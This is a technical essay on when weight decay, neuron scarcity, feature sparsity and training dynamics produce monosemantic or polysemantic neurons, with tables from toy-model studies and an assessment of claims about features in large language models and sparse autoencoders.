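Shenouda and colleagues proved a version of this for neurons that are merely similar. If two neurons serve separate sets of outputs and their input weights point in nearly the same direction, letting one neuron serve both sets lowers the sum of the loss and the weight decay penalty. The penalty falls by a fixed amount, while the change in the loss shrinks to zero as the two directions approach each other. How close the directions must be depends on the data and the strength of weight decay, and the theorem gives no general figure. They conclude that weight decay encourages features that are useful for several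 tasks.

A neuron shared in this way is not necessarily polysemantic, because it may detect a single feature and pass it on to many outputs. To find out when a neuron should respond to several features, we have to compare the output vectors those features require.

If the two features that never occur together each require an output vector of length 1, the smallest penalty depends on the angle between these vectors. The figures below are for a ReLU layer without biases and follow from the definition of the penalty.

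| Angle between required outputs | Cost of two monosemantic neurons | Smallest cost | Neurons in the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1.41 | All fire on both features |
| 30° | 2 | 1.73 | At least one fires on both |
| 60° | 2 | 1.93 | At least one fires on both |
| 90° | 2 | 2 | Each fires on one feature |
| 180° | 2 | 2 | Each fires on one feature |

The 90-degree dividing line follows from the dot products of each actual output with the required one, y₁ or y₂. These two dot products add up to 2. A neuron that fires with values z₁ and z₂ on the two features contributes v · (z₁y₁ + z₂y₂) to this total. If the angle between y₁ and y₂ is 90 degrees or more, the vector in brackets is no longer than (z₁, z₂), which is no longer than w. The neuron therefore contributes at most |v||w|, and the total penalty can't be below 2. At a smaller angle, a neuron that fires on both features can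 contribute more to the total than it adds to the penalty.

Weight decay thus favors monosemantic neurons when features require clearly different outputs, and polysemantic neurons when the outputs are similar. The preference for sharing a neuron is weak unless the outputs are close. When they are 60 degrees apart, sharing reduces the weight penalty by only 3%.

Even with enough neurons, the penalty doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose a layer has to write four features into two output dimensions as the compass points east, west, north and south. The features are then in superposition in the output. Each has its own input coordinate, and the features never occur together. Four monosemantic neurons can do the job, and so can these four:

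| Neuron | Fires on | Output vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | East, north | (½, ½) |
| 2 | East, south | (½, −½) |
| 3 | West, north | (−½, ½) |
| 4 | West, south | (−½, −½) |

When the east feature is present, neurons 1 and 2 fire with value 1 and their outputs add up to (1, 0), as required. The other three features work in the same way. Each neuron has input weights of length √2 and an output vector of length 1/√2, and the product of these lengths is 1. The products add up to 4, the same total as for the monosemantic neurons, and no network that computes these outputs can have a smaller total. Both networks compute the right outputs with four directions, and weight decay does not favor either one.

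### Too few neurons

If each of 5,000 features needs an output at right angles to all the others, the best network has 5,000 monosemantic neurons. A layer with only 1,000 neurons must leave some features unrepresented or have some neurons that respond to more than one feature. Chizat and Bach's theorem doesn't cover this tradeoff because it assumes unlimited width.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a network that uses a matrix W to compress a vector x of n features into m dimensions, then reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each feature is zero with some probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

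Representing a feature lowers the error on that feature, but causes interference if its direction overlaps with others. With five features in two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important when all the features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

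Two equally important features in one dimension show why sharing a dimension works better when features are rare. Let p be the probability that a feature is present. The network can represent one feature perfectly and always output the average for the other, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can give the features opposite directions, W = (1, −1). ReLU then removes the interference when only one feature is present, so errors occur only when both are, and the expected error is p²/3.

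| Probability p | Error if one feature is dropped | Error if both share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is the better strategy once each feature is present less than about 57% of the time. In the trained networks, the switch between strategies was also abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to a phase change.

The compressed dimensions in this model have no activation function, so they aren't neurons in the sense of the two-layer theory. In another version, Elhage and colleagues put ReLU on the hidden layer and gave it five neurons for ten features. The neurons were monosemantic when features were common and became polysemantic as features became rarer.

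Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, calculated which features should share. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the feature's direction. Capacity is 1 if the direction is at right angles to all others and ½ for each member of an opposite pair. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. In their model the correct output is a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², and the network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares its weighted sum.

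For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the solution depends on the kurtosis k, which here is the average of x⁴. A feature gets its own dimension if its importance v is above a threshold λ, which rises as dimensions become scarcer. The network ignores the feature if v is below 2λ/(k − 1). If v is between these limits, the feature shares dimensions with other features.

At a kurtosis of 3, the value for a bell curve, the two limits coincide and no features share dimensions. Rarer features have a higher kurtosis. If a feature is present in a third of inputs and its values in those inputs follow a bell curve, its kurtosis is 9, and such features share dimensions when their importance is between λ/4 and λ. If it is present in 1% of inputs, its kurtosis is 300 and the lower limit falls below 0.01λ.

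This exact threshold is specific to the quadratic model, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* against using it to treat sparsity as a universal criterion. However, Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern in two-layer networks with several other activation functions.

Neither of these objectives contains a weight penalty. Features share neurons because the network would otherwise predict less well. In the √2 example, by contrast, two monosemantic neurons would predict perfectly but incur a larger weight penalty.

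### The same loss with different neurons

A network with plenty of neurons may still end up with polysemantic ones, depending on how training goes. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated 512 features, with an average of eight present in each input, and projected them into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. A layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover all 512 values. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when features were presented one at a time.

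Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but differed greatly in how many of their neurons were monosemantic. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low learning rates, most neurons were polysemantic. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that these solutions lie in separate basins of the loss, because the number of monosemantic neurons changed little after the loss had levelled off.

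The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which presumably help to filter out interference. So Jermyn and colleagues started all biases near −1 and let them shrink slowly. The resulting networks were mostly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss. But these networks still had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions, which together computed a rough linear estimate of all the features.

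Extra width also helped. With more neurons than features, the networks that started with negative biases did slightly better than the others, but with 256 to 512 neurons they did slightly worse. When the task was to compute absolute values instead, however, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

These results agree with the compass example in that the objective doesn't determine which of the two kinds of neuron the network learns. They don't test the weight penalty, because Jermyn and colleagues penalized only the biases, and only for the first half of training.

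### Polysemantic neurons by accident

The initial weights can also determine whether a neuron becomes polysemantic. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, the network again reconstructs its input through a hidden layer, but the layer has at least as many units as there are features. Each training input contains exactly one feature. An L1 penalty on the hidden values pushes each feature to use a single unit, usually the one with the largest initial weight for that feature.

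Two features sometimes pick the same unit. With m units this happens to any given pair with probability 1/m. Half the time the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them has to move elsewhere. The other half of the time the signs are opposite. The ReLU at the output then removes the interference and nothing pushes the features apart. For n features, the expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about

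n² / 4m.

With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 units and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths matched it well. Eliminating polysemantic units through width alone would take a layer of roughly n² units, or about 65,000 for 256 features. The report proposes, but does not test, a remedy that needs fewer resources, which is to split a polysemantic unit into two slightly different copies and train a little longer.

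The result depends on unusual conditions. Developers rarely penalize hidden values in this way. One commenter predicted that most of the effect would disappear if features sometimes occurred together, since a shared unit would then cause errors. The hidden units are also linear, so a single unit can represent one feature with a positive value and another with a negative one. A ReLU neuron with input weights (1, −1) fires only on the first feature, which rules out this kind of sharing, though other kinds may remain. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, the later workshop paper by Lecomte and colleagues on the same idea, shows that noise in the neurons can also produce the effect.

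### Why the studies disagree about rare features

Elhage and colleagues found more sharing when features were rarer, as did Scherlis and colleagues. Jermyn and colleagues studied a case where something different was scarce, and found that polysemantic neurons took over as features became more common.

| Study | Features | Hidden units | Effect of rarer features | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
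| Elhage and colleagues, ReLU hidden layer | 10 | 5 | More polysemantic neurons | Neurons |
| Scherlis and colleagues | 6 | 3 | More sharing | Neurons |
| Jermyn and colleagues | 512 | 1,024 | Fewer polysemantic neurons | Input dimensions |
| *Incidental polysemanticity* | 256 | 256 to 4,096 | Not tested | Nothing |

When a network has too few neurons for all its features and the features are common, it drops the less important ones, and the rest can each have their own neuron. As features become rarer, sharing neurons becomes worthwhile, so the network represents more features and its neurons become polysemantic.

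Jermyn and colleagues gave the network enough neurons but compressed the features into 64 input dimensions. The network can identify the features when few are present at once, but with many present the input no longer contains enough information for exact recovery, and the network uses polysemantic neurons that give approximate answers. This shift to polysemantic neurons began at about 16 features per input, a quarter of the number of dimensions, and at about 128 almost no monosemantic neurons were left. Monosemantic neurons also became less common when features were extremely rare, but Jermyn and colleagues attribute this to the biases shrinking before the network had learned the features.

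In the two-layer theory's margin problem, a feature that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a million times. Frequency can still affect which solution training reaches, and with weight decay it matters because it affects the loss.

### Neurons that specialize in one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of monosemantic neurons in ordinary two-layer networks. Their task divides clearly into features because each input belongs to one of 25 clusters and each cluster has its own output rule.

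An input has 60 coordinates. The first 25 identify the cluster, with one coordinate close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The next 25 are random, and the correct output is a quadratic, cubic, sine or hyperbolic tangent function of just one of them, plus a little noise. That coordinate is different for each cluster. The last ten coordinates are irrelevant. A neuron that fired on two clusters would usually respond to the wrong coordinate in one of them, which is a good reason for clusters to have separate neurons.

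Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks of 4,096 neurons on 500,000 examples, using Adam and very small initial weights. They ranked neurons by |a||w|, or a similar product for gated neurons, and counted as active the smallest set that made up 99.9% of the total. They called an active neuron specialized if its input weights lay close to the plane of one cluster's two coordinates, with a cosine of at least 0.9. For a gated neuron, both input vectors had to meet this test for the same cluster. ReGLU is SwiGLU with ReLU in place of SiLU.

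A specialized neuron counts as mostly monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation comes from its own cluster. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Activation | Active neurons | Specialized, share of active | Mostly monosemantic, share of specialized | Both, share of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
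| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

Chance doesn't explain these numbers. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomly rotated each neuron's weights within the two groups of 25 coordinates, no neurons passed the test for specialization. A neuron that fired equally on all clusters would get only 4% of its squared activation from each.

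With ReLU, only about one active neuron in ten passes both tests. That is about 400 neurons, more than the roughly 170 with ReGLU, but almost 3,500 other active neurons don't pass. Some of those may also fire mainly on one cluster, since Abedsoltan and colleagues measured firing only for specialized neurons. But the threshold of one half is lenient, because a neuron can pass while nearly half of its squared activation comes from other clusters. On average, specialized ReLU neurons got 65% of their squared activation from one cluster, compared with 95% for ReGLU.

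Two harder versions used 50 clusters whose centres lay in only 20 dimensions, so the directions that identified them had to overlap. In one version the output depended on a single direction in each cluster, and in the other on three. These are the shares of active neurons that passed both tests:

| Activation | 25 clusters, separate coordinates | 50 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, three directions each |
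|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| GELU | 36% | 49% | 56% |
| ReGLU | 42% | 75% | 95% |
| SwiGLU | 41% | 27% | 36% |

In both harder versions, more than 99% of the specialized ReLU neurons were mostly monosemantic. Monosemantic neurons can therefore develop even when the clusters they detect are in superposition in the input.

Weight decay can't be the main cause, because Abedsoltan and colleagues chose its strength by performance on held-out data, which gave 10⁻⁶ in the first experiment and exactly zero for ReLU in both versions with 50 clusters. Their theorem suggests that the cause is early training. They proved that in a two-layer ReLU network with small initial weights and unlimited data, each neuron turns toward the plane of a single cluster. Each neuron's cluster is random. If the network has at least K log(K/η) neurons, then with probability 1 − η each of the K clusters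 has at least one neuron. For 25 clusters and a probability of 99%, that is 196 neurons.

This resembles Lyu and colleagues' proof for leaky ReLU, where small initial weights also let neurons align before they affect one another. The new theorem covers only the early phase, uses the same cubic rule in every cluster, and doesn't prove that a neuron stays silent on other clusters. In the measurements, neurons often did fire on other clusters. A third of the specialized ReLU neurons in the first experiment failed the test for firing.

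A second theorem gives a reason specialization could be useful. Under idealized conditions, a norm-limited network can learn such data from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the number of clusters, while kernel methods that use one set of input directions for all clusters can't. The proof constructs a network with specialized neurons to show that a good solution exists, but it doesn't show that the fitted network has such neurons.

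The study is good evidence that standard training can produce monosemantic neurons without any special constraint. But all its networks have one hidden layer, and its data are synthetic regression problems whose well-separated clusters never occur together. In text, by contrast, a single token can have many features at once.

### When to expect each kind of neuron

The table combines the results for the penalty with those from the toy models. The first two rows assume perpendicular input directions, no biases and features that never occur together.

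| Situation | Expected neurons | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough neurons, required outputs less than 90° apart | At least some polysemantic | Weight penalty |
| Enough neurons, required outputs 90° or more apart | Monosemantic, but possibly a tie if features outnumber output dimensions | Weight penalty |
| Too few neurons, common features | Monosemantic for the most important features, none for the rest | Prediction error |
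| Too few neurons, rare features | Polysemantic for all but the most important features | Prediction error |
| Enough neurons, too many features at once for the input dimensions | Polysemantic | Prediction error |
| Small initial weights, separate clusters with their own rules | Many aligned with one cluster, some of them monosemantic | Early training |

As Shi and colleagues point out, we can't tell why a neuron is polysemantic from its responses alone. Training the same model at several widths could help separate the causes. Polysemantic neurons caused by a shortage of neurons should become rarer once there is a neuron for every feature. Accidental ones should decline roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width. Those that exist because two features require similar outputs should remain at any width.

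## Judge specific claims about features in large models

We rate six claims about features in large models by how well the two-layer theory supports them, given the earlier checks. A claim rated "not supported" may still be true for other reasons.

| Claim | What decides it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A large model uses only a few of its neurons | The theorem's limit is far above the width of any layer | Not supported |
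| Each active neuron stands for one feature | The penalty can favour neurons that respond to several features | Not supported |
| Features are separate directions in the residual stream | The theorem's directions belong to neurons, not to properties of the text | Not supported |
| Weight decay removes unneeded features | Normalization weakens the link between weight size and function | Not supported |
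| A sparse autoencoder recovers the units that training favoured | It penalizes activations, and the theory penalizes weights | Not supported |
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset adds only a few new units | With few examples, the limit can fall below the width of a layer | Supported under named conditions |

### The case for treating one MLP layer as a two-layer network

The best argument for applying the theory to transformers works one layer at a time. Shenouda and colleagues point out that each layer of a deep network is itself a two-layer network with several outputs. Suppose we freeze everything in a transformer except one ReLU MLP layer. Its inputs are then fixed, and so are the vectors it has to add to the residual stream. We can still rescale each neuron's input weights w and output vector v, so weight decay still amounts to a penalty on the sum of |v||w|.

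This rescaling works whatever surrounds the neuron. If a network of any architecture minimizes loss plus weight decay, w and v must have equal length for every ReLU neuron, because otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty. The lengths approach equality even if training never reaches a minimum. Under gradient flow, the loss changes |w|² and |v|² at the same rate, so weight decay of strength λ shrinks the difference between them in proportion to e^(−2λt).

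The argument also fits the neurons in some current models. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's model of that name uses squared ReLU in its MLP layers. The contribution of such a neuron scales with P = |v||w|², and the smallest sum of squared weights for a given P is 3(P/2)^(2/3). Splitting one neuron into eight equal copies therefore doubles the penalty, as in a gated layer with ReLU, so weight decay favours merging them.

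### The reply

Later work by two of the same researchers weakens the analogy. In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) found that the penalty stops favouring few neurons for each output when a network has many outputs, and an MLP layer has thousands.

Suppose a neuron with input weights of length 1 already has an output vector of length 1. Adding a weight of 0.1 on one more output raises its penalty from 1 to √1.01, an increase of about 0.005. Spreading the same contribution over ten similar neurons, with 0.01 each, adds only about 0.0005 in total. Once neurons are in use for other outputs, the penalty on any single output is nearly quadratic, so it favours spreading the contribution over many neurons.

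Nakhleh and colleagues proved that training a one-input network on two or more outputs almost always has a unique optimal solution, which joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. In the earlier example with four points, one optimal solution had a single kink at 0. Adding a second output with unrelated labels normally leaves only the solution with kinks at −1 and 1. The unique solution needs at most about as many neurons as there are examples, but it is generally not the sparsest one.

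With several inputs, their result is approximate, and the error shrinks like T^(−1/4) for T outputs. Ignoring constants, that is still 0.125 for 4,096 outputs. The penalty can also still switch off whole neurons, so the layer may be sparse overall. But the reply undermines the idea that each output depends on its own small set of neurons.

Freezing the other layers is also a problem because it fixes the size of the vectors that the MLP layer has to add, whereas a transformer with normalization can shrink the whole stream, and the weights with it, without changing its output. Both papers also describe global optima, which gradient descent may not reach. Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that each theory of deep learning captures a real mechanism, but only under its own assumptions. The one-layer argument identifies a real pressure on neurons but doesn't show how strong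 that pressure is in a transformer.

### "A large model uses only a few of its neurons"

For a network with one output, the counting argument guarantees an optimal solution with at most one neuron per training example. In language-model pretraining, every predicted token is an example. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens. Each of its layers contains 385 small MLPs, called experts, with 3,072 neurons each, or about 1.2 million neurons per layer. A limit of one neuron per token is about 28 million times that number, so it would hold even if a layer used all its neurons.

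The same conclusion holds for other recent models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion training tokens and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion. Layers in models without experts are even narrower, typically with 10⁴ to 10⁵ neurons. An MLP layer also has many outputs, and the general limit for multiple outputs is higher than one neuron per example.

Shenouda and colleagues' sharper limit is r × q neurons, where r is the number of dimensions that a layer's neuron values span and q is the number that its output vectors span. The outputs are weighted sums of the neuron values, so r is at least q and the limit is at least q². The table applies this to the layer sizes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Llama 3 models use SwiGLU, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the figures only show the scale.

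| Model | Neurons per layer | Output dimensions | Largest q for which the limit could exclude anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 4,096 | 119 |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,672 | 8,192 | 169 |
| Llama 3 405B | 53,248 | 16,384 | 230 |

The layer's outputs would have to stay within 1% to 3% of the available dimensions across all the training text, which seems unlikely. Even in an image classifier, the sharper limit was most useful for the layer just before the ten class outputs. Shenouda and colleagues could remove most of the neurons in AlexNet's last hidden layer, but they cut the layer before it only from 4,096 neurons to 2,369, and the one before that from 9,216 to 8,208. Most layers of a language model are more like those earlier layers, because many later computations depend on their outputs.

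DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses few neurons on any one token because it runs only seven of a layer's 385 experts, or 1.8% of the layer's neurons. This activation sparsity isn't evidence that training favours few neurons overall, because the model's designers chose how many experts run on each token, and different tokens use different experts.

The claim could still be true, because an upper limit doesn't show how many neurons a model uses. We could settle it only by counting neuron directions over a broad sample of text.

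### "Each active neuron stands for one feature"

This claim fails even if a layer has few neuron directions. As the previous section showed, the penalty can favour a shared neuron when two features require similar outputs, and a shortage of neurons can also make sharing worthwhile.

The claim also fails if we define a neuron's feature as the output it affects. In the one-input theorem of Nakhleh and colleagues, every neuron normally contributes to every output, even when the outputs are unrelated.

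One feature can also correspond to several neurons. Bereska and Gavves list a hypothesis that noise during training, such as dropout, causes this. An auditor who counted neurons would in that case count the same feature several times. Monosemantic neurons exist in trained models, but the evidence for them comes from examining what particular neurons respond to.

### "Features are separate directions in the residual stream"

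The theory bears on directions in the residual stream because an MLP neuron's input weights are a direction in the normalized stream. A layer with few neuron directions would depend only on the normalized stream's components along those directions. It doesn't follow that each of these directions is a feature.

Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle in two dimensions of the residual stream. The circle's two coordinates depend on each other, so if we define a feature as something that can't be split into simpler independent parts, the time of day is one feature that occupies a plane. An MLP layer that has to respond differently to eight parts of the day could use eight neurons, each pointing at a different place on the circle. The eight neuron directions would then all belong to one feature, which is a plane rather than a single direction.

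One neuron can also read a mixture of several features. Weight decay doesn't favour any particular orientation of the residual stream. Probes and sparse autoencoders provide good evidence that many features in trained models are close to directions. This evidence doesn't depend on the two-layer theory, which adds little to it.

### "Weight decay removes unneeded features"

Weight decay can remove redundant neurons from a small ReLU network, but in a transformer with normalization, the penalty is no longer tied in a fixed way to the function the network computes. The usual optimizer is also changing. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published training recipes use Muon, with a weight decay of around 0.1.

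With these settings, a weight that receives no updates fades away. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained for roughly 350,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, enough to shrink such a weight to about a thousandth of its initial size. But a neuron that receives no updates usually doesn't fire on any input, so no feature is lost when it fades. If a useless neuron receives a little gradient noise, it may not fade, because Muon enlarges the weak directions of a gradient along with the strong ones.

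Recent experiments suggest that weight decay helps mainly in another way. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, trained transformers with squared ReLU and used weight decay for only part of each run. They applied it to a model with 1.4 billion parameters for the first 44% of training. When they switched it off, the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without weight decay, but by the end of training it was 0.0275 lower.

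When Arefin and colleagues limited weight decay to 10% of training, it helped at the start and hurt when it began 60% of the way through. This suggests that weight decay doesn't help by removing surplus features, because if it did, it should help once the model has learned some.

They also tested the mechanism directly in a model with 162 million parameters by holding the size of every weight matrix constant and copying only the relative step sizes (the size of each update compared with the weights) from earlier runs. Copying the steps from the run with early weight decay, rather than the run without it, lowered the final loss by about 0.022. The two original runs had differed by 0.017. Most of the gain came from steps after the decay had ended, when the weights were smaller because of it and each update was therefore relatively larger.

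When the weight norm is constant, no penalty can remove neurons, so this benefit can't require removing them. But Arefin and colleagues measured loss, not neurons, so weight decay might still remove some neurons without affecting the loss much. The controlled comparison proposed in the section on normalization would show whether it does.

### "A sparse autoencoder recovers the units that training itself favoured"

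Both the autoencoder and the two-layer theory use an L1 penalty, which makes this claim tempting. But the two penalties add up different things. A standard sparse autoencoder is itself a two-layer ReLU network,

x̂ = Σ v_k · ReLU(w_k · x + b_k),

where each k is one dictionary entry and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. We can therefore calculate both penalties for the same network:

- The autoencoder's penalty is the sum of |v_k| · ReLU(w_k · x + b_k), averaged over inputs. An entry adds to it only when it is active.
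- The variation norm is the smallest possible sum of |v_k||w_k|, with the biases left free. An entry adds its full weight to this sum even if it fires on one input in a million.

Suppose the activations encode ten yes-or-no properties, each as a coordinate of 1 or −1, and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. One dictionary has two entries for each property, one for "yes" and one for "no". A second dictionary has one entry for each of the 1,024 combinations. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector exactly.

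| Dictionary | Entries | Active per input | Autoencoder's penalty | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per answer | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One entry per combination | 1,024 | 1 | 3.16 | 5,120 |

In the first dictionary, every entry has weights of length 1 and fires with value 1. In the second, an entry has to fire on its own combination but not on those that differ in a single property. It does this with an output vector of length 1, input weights of length 5 and a negative bias, and fires with value √10, or about 3.16. No dictionary can have a smaller activation penalty, because each input has length √10 and the outputs of the active entries have to add up to that input.

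The autoencoder's penalty therefore favours the dictionary of combinations, but in this example the dictionary whose entries match the ten properties has a total weight 256 times smaller. A real autoencoder has too few entries to store every combination of features, but its penalty still rewards entries for common combinations.

The two approaches also predict different numbers of units. Bereska and Gavves describe the view that a trained network is a compressed version of a larger, sparser network in which each neuron represents one concept. If that view is right, an autoencoder may recover the larger network's neurons, which would outnumber those in the real model. The two-layer theory predicts that the model needs fewer distinct neurons than it has. An autoencoder could find real features either way, but finding them wouldn't show that the weight penalty had selected them.

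### "Fine-tuning on a small dataset adds only a few new units"

With a few hundred examples, the counting argument can finally exclude something. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 300 texts, each with a yes-or-no label, by adding new neurons that correct a single score. At most 300 new neurons are needed to reach the optimum. This is about 2% of the width of an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B. The result depends on several assumptions:

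- Each text has one label, and the new neurons affect only one score. With many outputs, the general limit is the square of the number of examples, or 90,000 neurons here. It falls below the layer's 14,336 neurons only with 119 examples or fewer.
- The new neurons are all in one layer and use ReLU or a similar activation, with no normalization between them and the score. The rest of the model stays fixed.
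- The penalty covers the new neurons' weights and is smallest when those weights are zero.
- Training reaches a global optimum, and specifically a sparse one if there are several.

The first condition excludes much ordinary fine-tuning. If the 300 texts are 500-token answers and the model learns to predict every token, there are 150,000 examples, and even the single-output limit is about ten times the width of the layer.

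When fine-tuning, developers usually change the existing neurons instead of adding new ones. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out what a penalty on weight changes favours in this case for two-layer ReLU networks with one output, whose output weights are reset before fine-tuning.

Suppose pretraining leaves a neuron with input weights of length 1, and its output weight is then reset to zero. If the new task needs a contribution of 0.1 in this neuron's direction, getting it by changing the output weight adds about 0.01 to the penalty. Getting it from an idle neuron, whose weights are all zero, adds 0.2. The penalty is L1-like for idle neurons, so it favours using few of them. For existing neurons it is nearly quadratic, so splitting the contribution equally among ten identical ones lowers the penalty from about 0.01 to 0.001.

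Experiments with small networks fit this account. Lippl and Lindsey pretrained networks to imitate a teacher with six neurons and then fine-tuned them on a second teacher that shared some of those neurons. The fine-tuned networks predicted new data better than networks trained from scratch or networks in which only the output weights changed. They seemed to reuse old features and learn new ones where necessary.

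The evidence from deeper networks is less direct. Lippl and Lindsey fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image network, on two new classes. It used a small part of the space its pretrained features occupied, but only if they first scaled down its weights. A vision transformer did so without rescaling. These tests measured dimensions rather than neurons. The penalty on the change in weights is also a simplification, since gradient descent doesn't exactly minimize that change, and ordinary weight decay pulls weights toward zero instead of toward their pretrained values.

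Even where the claim holds, it limits only the number of new neurons. The same theory allows behaviour to change through small adjustments to thousands of old neurons, so an auditor who compares a model before and after fine-tuning could miss a change by looking only for new ones.
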